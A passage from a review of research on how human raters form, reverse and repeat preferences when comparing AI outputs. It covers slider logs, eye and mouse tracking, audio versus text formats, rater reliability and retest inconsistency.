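- **Confidence in the choice:** People were more confident when they were more certain of the ratings, but the effect was only about a quarter as large as that of the gap between the ratings.
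- **Response time:** Certainty had no detectable effect (p = 0.586), although people did choose faster when the gap was larger.

Lee and Coricelli describe certainty as affecting all three, but only the result for confidence is statistically clear. They also found that people tended to choose the snack whose value they were more certain about. Frömer and colleagues later found that this depends on expectations, so certainty should make people more likely to choose a good option but not a poor one.

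Neither snack experiment tracked which option people leaned toward during a choice, so they cannot show whether a reversal predicts low confidence. Eye movements can partly substitute for this missing data. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (2020), Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues recorded where people looked while they chose between snacks or between patches of dots. Each option was visible only while the person looked at it. People who shifted their gaze between the options more often on a trial were less confident in their choice, even after the researchers accounted for response time and the difference between the options.

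This held for both snacks and dots. But someone can look back and forth many times while favouring the same option throughout, so a shift of gaze is not a reversal. A long look also doesn't necessarily mean that a person likes what they see. When Sepulveda and colleagues asked participants which snack they would rather not eat, participants looked longer at the one they liked less.

### From dots and snacks to long answers

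The reversal rates probably don't apply to people reading AI outputs. Participants in the dot experiments made thousands of quick judgements, often with feedback after each one. A rater may spend minutes on a single pair and never learn whether the choice was good. Rereading also takes more effort than moving a hand a few centimetres, so raters may stick with a choice they doubt.

The explanation based on processing delays also applies only to quick changes of mind. It may account for a slider that moves just after a clip ends, but not for a change of mind 20 seconds later. Resulaj and colleagues say their model would need extending to cover changes that depend on memory or on a new way of judging. Both kinds of change are likely with long texts.

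The evidence in a text is also less uniform than in a dot display, where one moment is much like another and no single dot settles the question. A single sentence, such as the hot-water advice in the jumper example, can settle a comparison between texts. A rater who changes their mind because of such a sentence could be more confident than before, unlike most people in Kaanders and colleagues' experiments.

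The link between initial doubt and later reversal is more likely to carry over to people rating AI outputs, because Kaanders and colleagues found it when people had seen both options and could go back to them. Raters usually choose what to reread, as people did under free viewing. If they mainly reread the answer they already prefer, they may miss a flaw in it that they would have noticed by comparing the two afresh.

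## Ratings recorded while people hear or read two AI responses

Broukhim and colleagues had people compare real AI responses and logged how their ratings changed during each comparison, including "reversals after listening to both clips", which are late reversals as defined earlier. The paper gives no rate for early or late reversals and doesn't relate reversals to ties, rating gaps or decision time. It does report how often listeners went back to a clip, how much the order of the responses mattered, and how well raters agreed.

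### How the study worked

The responses came from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The researchers drew 100 prompts at random from its unguided conversations, leaving out those meant to be controversial. Each prompt had two responses, and in a quarter of the pairs the lengths differed by at least 449 characters. A text-to-speech system read all 200 responses aloud in the same voice.

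The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned half to read the responses and half to listen to them. Twelve failed a check by preferring a nonsensical response, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person judged up to 20 pairs, so each response received eight to ten ratings in each format. A trial went as follows:

1. The rater read the conversation up to that point. Listeners read it too.
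2. The rater met the two responses one after the other, in an order that varied between raters.
3. The rater scored each response on its slider from 1 to 100. Listeners also scored the audio quality on a separate slider.
4. The rater chose A, Tie or B, and could write down a reason.

Listeners had to play each clip to the end before they could replay it, so a log can record when they had heard each clip in full. But a reader who moves the slider after 40 seconds may have done two full readings or a quick skim.

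Even for listeners, the log records only that the sound played. Someone whose mind wandered during the second clip may take in its content for the first time on a replay, even though the log already shows the clip as fully played.

### Replays and the order of the responses

Listeners replayed the first clip after hearing the second in 23.3% of audio trials, but the late reversal rate could be higher or lower. Some listeners may have changed their minds without replaying either clip, and the count leaves out replays of the second clip. The replays show that listeners often thought the first clip was worth hearing again.

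Raters scored a response about 2.6 points higher when it came second (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7), a recency effect. Adjusting for how listeners rated the audio quality reduced the difference only slightly, to 2.3 points.

Broukhim and colleagues found no difference in the effect between listeners and readers, and concluded that the effect comes from showing responses one at a time. But their estimate of the difference is imprecise, and the effect could be more than twice as large for readers as for listeners, or almost absent. Projects that collect text comparisons often show the two outputs side by side to reduce order effects, which isn't possible with long audio clips.

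An advantage of 2.6 points matters mainly in close pairs. If the gap between a rater's two scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is roughly what the audio ratings imply, the second response would score higher in about 54% of comparisons instead of 50%. Varying the order between raters cancels out the advantage in the averages, but each rater's label still includes it.

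The recency effect could cause some early reversals, if listeners lean towards the first response and then overrate the second because they heard it last. But the second response could also score higher without a change of mind, because people may score the first one cautiously when they don't know what is coming. The paper reports the order effect only for ratings, so we can't tell how often order decided the final choice.

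Average ratings did not drift over the 20 trials, although people worked faster over time. This only partly answers Lambert's concern that preferences may drift while a rater labels many examples, because raters can change which responses they prefer while the average stays steady.

### Smaller gaps behind audio choices

Listeners declared a winner on smaller differences in rating than readers did.

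| Gap between the two ratings | Listeners | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean when the rater chose a winner | 27.9 | 41.7 |
| Median when the rater chose a winner | 20 | 34 |
| Mean when the rater chose "Tie" | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The researchers describe this as a narrower decision threshold for audio. The gaps alone don't prove it, because listeners might have needed as large a difference as readers to pick a winner but found fewer large differences. In that case, listeners should have declared more ties than readers. But in a subset of 30 prompts, ties were about equally common, at 34% of trials for listeners and 36% for readers, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

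Listeners also used a slightly narrower range of the scale, but this doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers divided each gap by the spread of that rater's own scores, the audio gaps were still smaller.

The small gaps among listeners may also depend on the voice. In a follow-up on 30 prompts, the researchers tried three other voices. Two produced average gaps of about 26 points, close to the original voice's 28. The third produced a gap of 35, which falls between the original voice's 28 and the 39 for text, and the data were not enough to clearly distinguish it from either.

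A preference measured by sliders reverses more easily when the two ratings are close. Lowering the winner's rating by 25 points would reverse the order in more than half of the audio trials with a declared winner, but in fewer than half of the text trials. If listeners and readers revised their ratings by equal amounts, listeners would show more reversals. The paper doesn't report how large the revisions were.

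### How well raters agreed

Raters agreed poorly with one another, as we would expect if people's ratings were unstable. Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters or chance. For a single rater, it was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.094).

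Averaging over more raters helps because their individual errors partly cancel. If $\rho$ is the figure for one rater, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| Raters per response | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| About 9, as in the study | 0.81 | 0.74 |

By the conventions the researchers follow, reliability is poor with one rater, moderate with three or four, and good or nearly good with nine.

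These figures estimate how consistent the average rating would be with a new group of raters, not whether one rater would give the same score again. For the 30-prompt subset, the researchers also reported how much each source contributed to the variation in ratings. Among listeners, 17% came from differences between responses, 26% from some raters being more generous than others, and 57% from everything else. Among readers, the shares were 8%, 24% and 67%.

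The "everything else" share includes both unstable preferences and lasting differences in taste, which we can't separate because each person scored each response only once.

### Different winners for readers and listeners

The researchers also averaged the ratings within each format and compared which response won. Readers and listeners favored the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Because the readers and listeners were different people, the other 47 prompts don't show that anyone reversed a preference.

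Much of the disagreement could also come from having so few raters. In the 30-prompt subset, the researchers repeatedly split each format's raters into random halves. The two halves had the same winner 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners.

Each half had only four or five raters per response, so its averages were noisier than a full group's. If we again assume bell curves, the earlier formula for reversal rates suggests that two full groups using the same format would agree on about 58% to 61% of those prompts. The 53% figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so it isn't clearly below that range.

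The evidence is better that format matters for particular prompts. The researchers modelled the gap between the two ratings in each trial, and the model fit substantially better when the effect of format could vary from prompt to prompt (p < 0.001). That effect had a standard deviation of about 13 points across prompts, and it did not always favour the same response position or push all preferences one way.

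Readers and listeners disagreed most over a request for an interesting fact about fish. One response gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the response with three facts, by 82 points to 48, and one reader wrote that the other response "only gave one". Listeners preferred the response with a single fact, by 91 to 58, and one listener complained that the user had asked for just one fact.

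In another case, a response gave a reasonable film recommendation and then continued into an invented dialogue. Readers scored it about the same as the alternative, but listeners scored it 42 points lower. Unlike readers, listeners could not skip the dialogue on the first playback.

The researchers picked these cases because they had the largest differences out of 100, so chance probably exaggerates the differences. Still, the cases suggest that people may use different criteria when they listen than when they read. Across 658 written reasons, listeners more often mentioned the user and whether a response helped, while readers more often mentioned detail.

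### Counting reversals from the log

Researchers could use a log like this to count reversals directly if it records the time of each rating change. They would note which slider was higher after every change, and whether each switch came before or after both clips had played through once. A gap of less than about 4 points could count as no preference, since that was the average gap when listeners declared a tie.

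Some apparent late reversals would need to be excluded because the listener may have formed the preference earlier. Suppose a listener scores the first clip at 70, waits until the second has finished, and then sets the second clip's slider to 78. The log records a switch after both clips have finished, but the listener may have preferred the second clip since halfway through it. Researchers should count a reversal as late only if it happens after the listener has scored both clips.

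They could then check whether trials with a late reversal more often end in a tie, a small gap or a slow decision. Slow decisions would be harder to interpret, because moving a slider again and replaying a clip take time, so trials with a reversal would be longer even if the listener felt no doubt.

The final gap between the sliders is also an imperfect measure of how close the two responses were, because the rater who reversed set the sliders. The average ratings from the seven to nine other listeners would give an independent measure, but it would reflect their tastes rather than those of the rater who reversed. AI ratings could provide another measure. Broukhim and colleagues found that people agreed with each other more on pairs that AI models scored far apart.

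The simple two-look model predicts a late reversal rate close to 20% for a fairly reliable rater. With 920 trials, a rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The true margin would be wider, because each listener contributed 20 trials and some people probably change their minds more than others.

Such an analysis would still not directly test whether late reversals indicate uncertainty, because the measures the researchers describe don't include confidence. The written reasons might help, since a listener who wrote that they had missed a warning the first time probably changed their mind for a different reason than one who wrote that both responses were fine.

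### Logging the listening or locking the choice

*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where users type a request for a piece of music and receive two tracks from different AI systems. They then vote for A, B, a tie or "both bad". The site logs when they play and pause each track and how long they listen to it.

Users can play the tracks in any order and can vote once they have heard four seconds of each, which is 13% of a 30-second track. Someone who votes that early has not heard both tracks in full, so a change of mind before the vote can't count as late. Researchers could select the trials in which people apparently heard both tracks in full, but these would not be a random sample, since people may listen longer when they find the choice difficult. Total listening time isn't enough to identify these trials, because 30 seconds of listening could be the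 same opening played three times.

Music Arena also has no sliders that users adjust as they listen, so the final vote is the only record of which track they preferred. Its detailed listening logs can show that someone went back to the first track and then voted for it, but not which track they preferred before going back.

For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in ten Indian languages from over 1,900 native speakers. Raters listened to two samples of the same sentence and chose A, B, "both good" or "both bad". The interface then locked that answer, so raters could not change it after seeing six further questions on intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, noise, and whether the speech matched the text.

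The researchers locked the overall choice so that it would reflect an immediate judgement of the sound. They also wanted to avoid overloading raters and to keep them from adjusting the choice to fit their reasons. Raters can change their choice before submitting it, but not afterwards, even if a question about noise makes them notice a hiss they had ignored.

Locking people's answers preserves a mistake if the question about noise would have helped them notice a real fault, but it gives better labels if the question would have made them give too much weight to something that hardly bothered them.

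The lock stops the six detailed answers from influencing the overall choice, but a rater who has just chosen A may still describe A more favourably to be consistent. This makes one of the study's main results harder to interpret. Anand and colleagues trained a model to predict the overall choice from the six answers, and it was right 86.1% of the time in languages it had not been trained on. They conclude that raters use stable criteria that carry over between languages, but raters who justified a choice they had already made could produce the same pattern.

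We also can't treat the other 13.9% as changes of mind, because the model used only a yes-or-no version of each answer, and two raters can give the same six answers but care about different things. A study could measure how often raters want to change their overall choice by asking for it again after the six questions and keeping the first answer on record.

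## Eye and mouse records of raters comparing AI outputs

Text and images don't end at a time researchers can log, as a clip does, so researchers usually track a rater's eyes or mouse to tell what the rater has taken in. These records show where raters looked and when they went back, but not which output they preferred at the time.

### How researchers track looking and reading

An eye tracker estimates where on a screen a person is looking, dozens or hundreds of times a second. Software then separates fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot and take in information, from saccades, the rapid jumps between spots. Researchers mark out areas of the screen, such as the prompt and each output, and measure how long and how often people look at each.

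Eye trackers' estimates of where someone is looking are slightly off. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) checked their tracker and found an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. An error of that size hardly matters for a large picture, but it can place a fixation on the wrong line of a paragraph. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, a study of reading, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) corrected for this: when someone's gaze seemed to move right and change line at the same time, they assigned it to the line the person had already been reading. This correction would also erase any real jump of that kind.

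A mouse can replace the eye tracker, so people can take part from home. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (Wilcox, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes software that blurs all the text except a small region around the cursor, so people have to move the mouse to read. They can still skip words and go back. The cursor's position therefore shows which words were legible at each moment, whereas on an ordinary page people may leave the mouse in one place while they read.

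Researchers have to decide how long a visit must last to count as reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used the blurred-text method and ignored visits to a word that lasted less than 160 milliseconds or more than 4 seconds. It counted a section as read only if the cursor spent at least a second there. Some people in the pilot study complained that the method slowed them down.

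### Rereading and skipped endings

De Langis and colleagues used this method to build PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of AI responses with three raters per pair. Each of the 300 participants saw ten prompts, with two responses side by side below each, and chose the more helpful response. The responses averaged about 136 words. The researchers asked participants to read both responses carefully and told them they could reread anything.

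In 54% of trials, the rater left a section and later came back to it. Raters returned to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected response in 25.4%. Of those who reread anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last. The researchers found "loops", in which the rater moved back and forth between the two responses, in 17.7% of cases. Rereading seems more common than replaying was among Broukhim and colleagues' listeners, although their figure of 23.3% covers only the first clip.

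Raters often stopped before the end of a response. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. Some skipping is normal, because readers pass over words like "a" and "the" too quickly for the software to count them. But that would happen throughout a text and wouldn't explain the cluster near the end.

A rater who stops reading halfway through B never reaches full exposure, so any change of leaning in that trial counts as an early reversal, even if it happens just before the final answer and after several returns to A. The paper doesn't report how often raters reached the end of both responses, so we can't tell how many trials could have included a late reversal.

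Some raters may have skipped a section. Someone who visits the prompt and both responses makes at least two moves between sections, and someone who also rereads makes at least three. Raters reread in 54% of trials, so they would average at least 2.54 moves if they always visited all three sections, but de Langis and colleagues report 2.47. If they applied the one-second rule throughout, some raters must have spent less than a second on the prompt or one of the responses.

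The researchers think raters recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. Stopping early could also make a response seem weaker, because a rater who never reaches its best part has less reason to choose it. For example, if an answer about washing a wool jumper leaves its warning against hot water until the last line, a rater who stops early will judge the answer without having read the warning.

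Raters who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as raters who disagreed (58% and 57% of words). This is some evidence that skipping doesn't make the labels noisier. The labels could still be wrong, since three people who skip the same ending can agree and miss the same mistake. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of both responses, which would also increase the number of trials with full exposure.

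### Checking or indecision

In PreferRead, rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other (p = 0.001), but loops were more common among raters who disagreed (p = 0.002). These results seem to conflict, because every loop involves rereading.

The paper gives the test statistics for these comparisons but not the rates. We can roughly reconstruct the rates by assuming that each test used about 3,000 judgements and that 59% of them agreed, the overall figure.

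| Behaviour | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reread any section | 57% | 50% |
| Looped between responses | 16% | 20% |
| Reread without looping | 41% | 30% |

On these estimates, people who agreed were modestly more likely to go back without looping, and people who disagreed were slightly more likely to loop. About four in five of the raters who disagreed did not loop, so the absence of a loop is a poor indicator of whether others will give the same answer. The p-values also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the tests treat all judgements as independent although each person made ten.

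One explanation is that the two behaviours have different purposes. A rater who is checking already leans towards one response and goes back to confirm that it is as good as they thought. An undecided rater has no steady preference and moves between the responses looking for a reason to choose one. Checking should be common when one response is clearly better and raters tend to agree, while indecision should be common in close pairs, where raters tend to disagree.

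Raters' tendency to finish on the response they choose fits this account, and de Langis and colleagues describe it as a final confirmation. But a change of mind can produce the same pattern, as in this invented example of two raters who both read A and B in full.

| What the cursor shows | Leaning of a rater who is checking | Leaning of a rater who changes their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Reads A | A | A |
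| Reads B | A | B |
| Goes back to A | A | A |
| Chooses A | A | A |

The second rater made an early reversal while reading B and a late one after going back to A, but the first made none.

Careful people may reread more and also be more likely to notice what other careful people notice, which could also explain the link between rereading and agreement. Participants varied a lot in how much they reread, although few reread in all ten trials or in none. Comparing each person's trials with and without rereading would help separate the effect of a careful habit from the effect of a particular pair.

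De Langis and colleagues found that people did not reread more often when the two responses were similar in meaning. However, similarity in meaning is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one response to the other. Two very different recipes can be equally good, and two cleaning instructions can be almost identical except for one dangerous step.

The paper also defines a loop inconsistently, as going back and forth at least once in one place and at least twice in another. Under the first definition, a single return from B to A would count as a loop, which we would expect from someone checking A.

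We can't tell from these records whether a rater who looped was unsure, because the researchers did not ask about confidence. A rater who disagrees with other people may also still have a stable preference. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging annotators who reread repeatedly as possibly low in confidence. Their results support this for loops and for longer paths between sections, which averaged 2.56 moves among raters who disagreed and 2.42 among those who agreed. But flagging all rereading would pick out judgements that agree with others slightly more often than average.

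### Gaze and confidence with AI images

Papadopoulos and colleagues had 30 people each judge 60 pairs of AI-generated images, for a total of 1,800 trials. The prompt and both images were on screen together, there was no time limit, and people took 11 seconds per trial on average. They chose an image with an arrow key and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers had left out images with severe faults, so most choices depended on fairly subtle differences.

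People switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low, 0.34 when it was medium and 0.31 when it was high. Over an 11-second trial, that is about 4.2 switches at low confidence and 3.4 at high. People in Sepulveda and colleagues' experiments with snacks and dots also switched more when they were less confident. People went back to each image about three times per trial, so most of these switches came after they had seen both. The study therefore mostly covers the period in which late reversals can happen.

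The researchers then tested whether a statistical model could identify high-confidence trials from people whose data it had not been trained on. Always guessing "not high" would have been 55% accurate. A model given only how long the person took was 58.1% accurate, and one given only the number of switches was 66.1% accurate. Adding all the other gaze measures reduced accuracy to 62.4%.

The advantage of switches over response time may be smaller than these figures suggest. Accuracy depends on each model's cutoff between high and not high confidence, so the researchers also reported how often each model would rank a random high-confidence trial above a random uncertain one: 70% for switches and 66% for response time. Even the better model would misclassify about a third of trials, so a developer who used it to discard doubtful labels would also discard many confident ones.

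People divided their gaze about equally between the images until roughly one second before they answered, and then looked increasingly at the one they were about to choose. By the time they pressed the key, about 80% of their gaze was on that image. This shift appeared at all three confidence levels. It was slightly weaker at low confidence (78%, against 82–84% at the other levels), but the difference could be chance. People reported low confidence in only about 10 of their 60 trials, so the comparison could also have missed a real difference.

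Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade. According to *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation* (2025), Shimojo and colleagues first observed it when people chose between faces, and found that it was stronger when the faces were similarly attractive. They suggested that looking at a face helps form the preference for it. One version of the drift-diffusion model includes this idea: the running total moves further towards an option while the person is looking at it, so it is more likely to reach a boundary while they are looking at the option they choose.

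But people may also look at an image because they have already decided and are about to press its key. In Sepulveda and colleagues' snack experiment, people asked which snack they would rather not eat tended to look last at the one they were about to name. The researchers conclude that gaze follows whatever is relevant to the question. The final shift in the image study may therefore predict the answer without showing when the preference formed.

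Gaze still predicted the choice without the last fixation, but less well. A model using only the last fixation was right 76% of the time, and one using everything else was right 67.6%. Over a whole trial, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, a difference small enough that someone could easily have favoured the other image for part of the trial.

The meaning of a gaze switch also depends on when it happens. *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making* reports that people who looked back and forth more before a decision were less confident, while those who did so more after it were more confident. The link before the decision held even when the options had disappeared, so those switches could not have been gathering new information from the screen. A rater who has settled on an answer but hasn't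 yet pressed the key may already be in the "after" stage, and anyone reading the record would then take their switches as signs of doubt.

### Predicting choices from behaviour

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) aimed to predict which response people preferred without asking them. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 online workers who chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked AI systems their own questions. In the paired version, two systems answered side by side, and the worker said which answer was better. The software used ordinary webcams to estimate where people looked, and recorded gaze and mouse positions about every tenth of a second.

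Models given only the questions and answers predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time. The researchers think this was because the answers rarely had errors that someone new to the topic would notice. A model that used behaviour, such as how long people spent on each answer and how far they read, reached 64%.

This improvement may be slightly overstated because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measures using all 695 comparisons, including those they later used to test the model. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7%, still above the text-only figure.

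Mouse data seemed to be more useful than gaze data. The model's accuracy fell to 60.9% without the mouse data and to 62.7% without the gaze data, although with 695 comparisons a gap this small could be chance. The mouse data helped partly because people had to move the mouse into the box to scroll through a long answer. With short answers, mouse and gaze positions were only weakly related, and the model relied more on gaze.

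Some people read steadily to the end of an answer, some stopped partway and reread what they had seen, and some hardly read the answer at all. People were more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it, which is consistent with the skipped endings in PreferRead. But this association doesn't show how the preference developed. Some measures also cover the whole session, including time after reading when people were recording a preference or typing the next question.

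In the OASST-ETC study, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read and rated one response, then read and rated another, then chose between them. People spent more time per word on responses labelled as rejected and made more fixations per word, but the differences were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The labels, however, came from the people who had ranked the responses for the original dataset. These labels matched the new readers' own choices in only 58% of trials, even though the researchers had picked the two responses ranked furthest apart for each prompt. In the other 42%, readers preferred the "rejected" response. The results therefore show how people read responses that others had ranked lower, not responses they were about to reject themselves. People also read the responses one at a time, so the study has no equivalent of the switches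 and loops in the side-by-side studies.

Going back within a text may mean something different from going back to another text. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 38 people read short AI texts in pairs. Texts that drew more backward eye movements tended to have higher ratings in an existing dataset. The researchers suggest that readers engage more deeply with better texts. But their analysis used the total number of backward movements, and longer texts allow more of them, so length could explain some of the link.

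He and colleagues also collected their readers' own ratings. For pairs in which a reader had a strong preference, adding eye movements to a text-based model raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 63.9%. The gain was smaller than in IFLLM, but both results suggest that reading behaviour contains some information about preferences that the text does not.

### Matching shifts of gaze to shifts of preference

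None of these studies recorded which output raters favoured from moment to moment, so their data can't be used to calculate a rate for early or late reversals. Gaze is not a reliable substitute, because raters can shift their gaze without changing their preference, or change their mind mid-sentence without looking away.

To get that rate, researchers would need to record what raters are reading and which output they favour at the same time. The sliders in Broukhim and colleagues' study could record which output a rater favours, but they would interfere with the blurred-text method, because a rater who moves the cursor to a slider can no longer read the text. Keys would work better, with raters pressing one when they start to favour A, another for B and a third for no preference, while the cursor or an eye tracker records what they are reading.

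The software could then find the moment at which the rater had reached the end of both responses and sort each change of leaning into early or late. It could also separate the explanations for rereading:

- **Checking:** The rater favours A before going back to A, and still favours it afterwards.
- **Late reversal:** The rater favours B before going back to A, and switches to A during or after the second reading.
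- **Indecision:** The rater presses the "no preference" key, or changes keys several times, while moving between the responses.

A confidence rating after the final answer would show whether people who reversed their preference late were less sure than those who checked but kept their answer. About 1,600 trials in PreferRead included rereading, so a study of the same size would probably have enough cases to compare.

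However, asking people to report a leaning could change what they do. If Slovic is right that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, a rater may settle on a leaning only because there is a key for it, and then stick to it. Researchers could test this by leaving out the keys in half the trials. If people reread less or choose differently when they have the keys, the measured reversal rate would not apply to ordinary rating.

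## Asking the same rater again

Showing a rater the same pair twice shows which output they prefer each time, which gaze and mouse records don't show. It needs only the original rating form and gives a repeat reversal rate. How well this rate measures the stability of a rater's preferences depends on how alike the pairs are, what the rater remembers, and what happened between the two ratings.

### From a repeat rate to a preference

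The formula for repeat reversals given earlier adds up two cases. A rater who independently chooses A with probability $p$ each time picks A and then B with probability $p(1-p)$, and B and then A with probability $(1-p)p$, so

$$P(\text{repeat reversal}) = 2p(1-p)$$

In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 51 of 75 choices, or 68.0%. If all the pairs were alike, a person who chose their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time would reverse their choice with probability $2p(1-p)$. Setting this to the observed 0.32 gives $p = 0.8$.

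The pairs were probably not alike, and very different mixtures produce the same 32%.

| Mixture of pairs | Repeat reversal rate | Average chance of choosing the favourite | Two choices each way if asked four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs at 80% | 32% | 80% | 15% |
| Half at 90%, half at 64% | 32% | 77% | 18% |
| 36% always the same, 64% coin tosses | 32% | 68% | 24% |

In the last row, people have no preference in most pairs and a fixed preference in the rest. For any mixture that gives this reversal rate, the average chance of choosing the favourite must be between 68% and 80%.

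Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these mixtures. The chance that all three answers match is $1 - 3p(1-p)$, which depends on $p(1-p)$ just as the reversal rate does, so it is 52% in every row. Researchers would have to ask at least four times and would need many pairs to distinguish 15% from 24%.

### What 75 comparisons can show

Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of 57% to 77% for the share of choices people repeat. If all pairs were alike, the probability $p$ that a rater picks the output they usually prefer could be from 0.68 to 0.87. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. If a tenth of the variation in consistency came from differences between people, the interval for the share of repeated choices would widen to about 53% to 80%.

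Some of the 24 failures to repeat a choice may have been ties, which counted as failures because all 75 original answers favoured one response. In the main dataset, 18% of judgements were ties. If 18% of the 75 retest answers were also ties, they would account for 13 or 14 of the failures, and only 10 or 11 would be switches to the other response. The repeat reversal rate would then be about 14%.

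When asked again, people repeated 17 of 29 "slightly better" choices (59%) and 34 of 46 "much better" ones (74%). If the pairs within each group were alike, these rates would mean that people choose the output they usually prefer 71% of the time in the first group and 85% in the second. The 95% interval for the 15-point difference in repeat rates runs from −7 to 37 points, so the data are compatible with a large difference or none.

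The researchers compare their reward model's 72.8% accuracy with the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their strong preferences, and say the model is approaching people's own consistency. But a model's accuracy can exceed the repetition rate, because that rate compares two noisy answers, while a model's predictions can be free of noise. A model that always predicted each person's usual choice would be right 85% of the time if people were equally consistent on every pair, and 74% if they always repeated their choice on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

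All of this assumes that a rater's two answers are independent. If raters remembered their earlier choices after three days, they would seem more consistent than they are. The same problem applies when a rater looks at a pair twice during one comparison.

### Different scores for identical replies

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings by the same person in existing data. They used software that compares the meaning of texts to find similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the person's scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts and scored the replies from 1 to 100, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

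We can't read these figures as repeat reversal rates. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. Where the replies differed, people may have liked one better than the other.

The researchers also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool, since a check in their appendix covers 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. PRISM's design suggests that most of those pairs were answers to the same opening prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants scored every answer.

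Pairing the answers to each opening prompt would produce roughly 40,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues found that the best and worst answers to a prompt were typically 52 points apart. Much of the 56.4% may therefore come from people telling good answers from bad ones.

In their strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases in which the person, prompt, reply and model were the same. This left 44 cases, with scores 15 to 90 points apart and an average difference of 35. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

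Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants continued each conversation with the model they had rated highest, and scored two replies from it at every further step. Two replies to a thank-you message could easily have the same wording. One of the 44 cases is a reply to such a message, scored 100 and 50, and the participant may have seen both copies at once. A greeting may also score lower when better greetings appear beside it.

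Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years, but the participants held new conversations with different models, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have repeated their old choices.

### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what they thought had caused the inconsistency.

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
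|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | An offer to change the subject from slavery, scored 90 and 59 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt, scored 91 and 50 |
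| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue but hasn't reached a firm view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers recommend treating each category differently. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and train on genuine preferences. In their scheme, inconsistency over time suggests a non-attitude, and inconsistency between two wordings of the same request suggests a constructed preference.

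Repeating a comparison can't by itself show whether a rater has no preference, a preference that depends on what they are thinking about, or a genuine preference. A rater with no preference who picks at random will reverse 50% of the time. So will a rater who prefers A when thinking about tone and B when thinking about accuracy, if each is equally likely to come to mind. A rater with no preference who always picks the shorter answer will never reverse, so their results will look like those of a rater with a genuine preference.

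The researchers therefore relied on the content of the replies, asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They take the close match between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they had used the content to assign the categories. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

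Comparing ratings of differently worded prompts has a similar problem. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The average rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other. Random answers would not tend to shift in the same direction, so many raters either reacted to the wording in the same way or saw a real difference that the researchers had missed.

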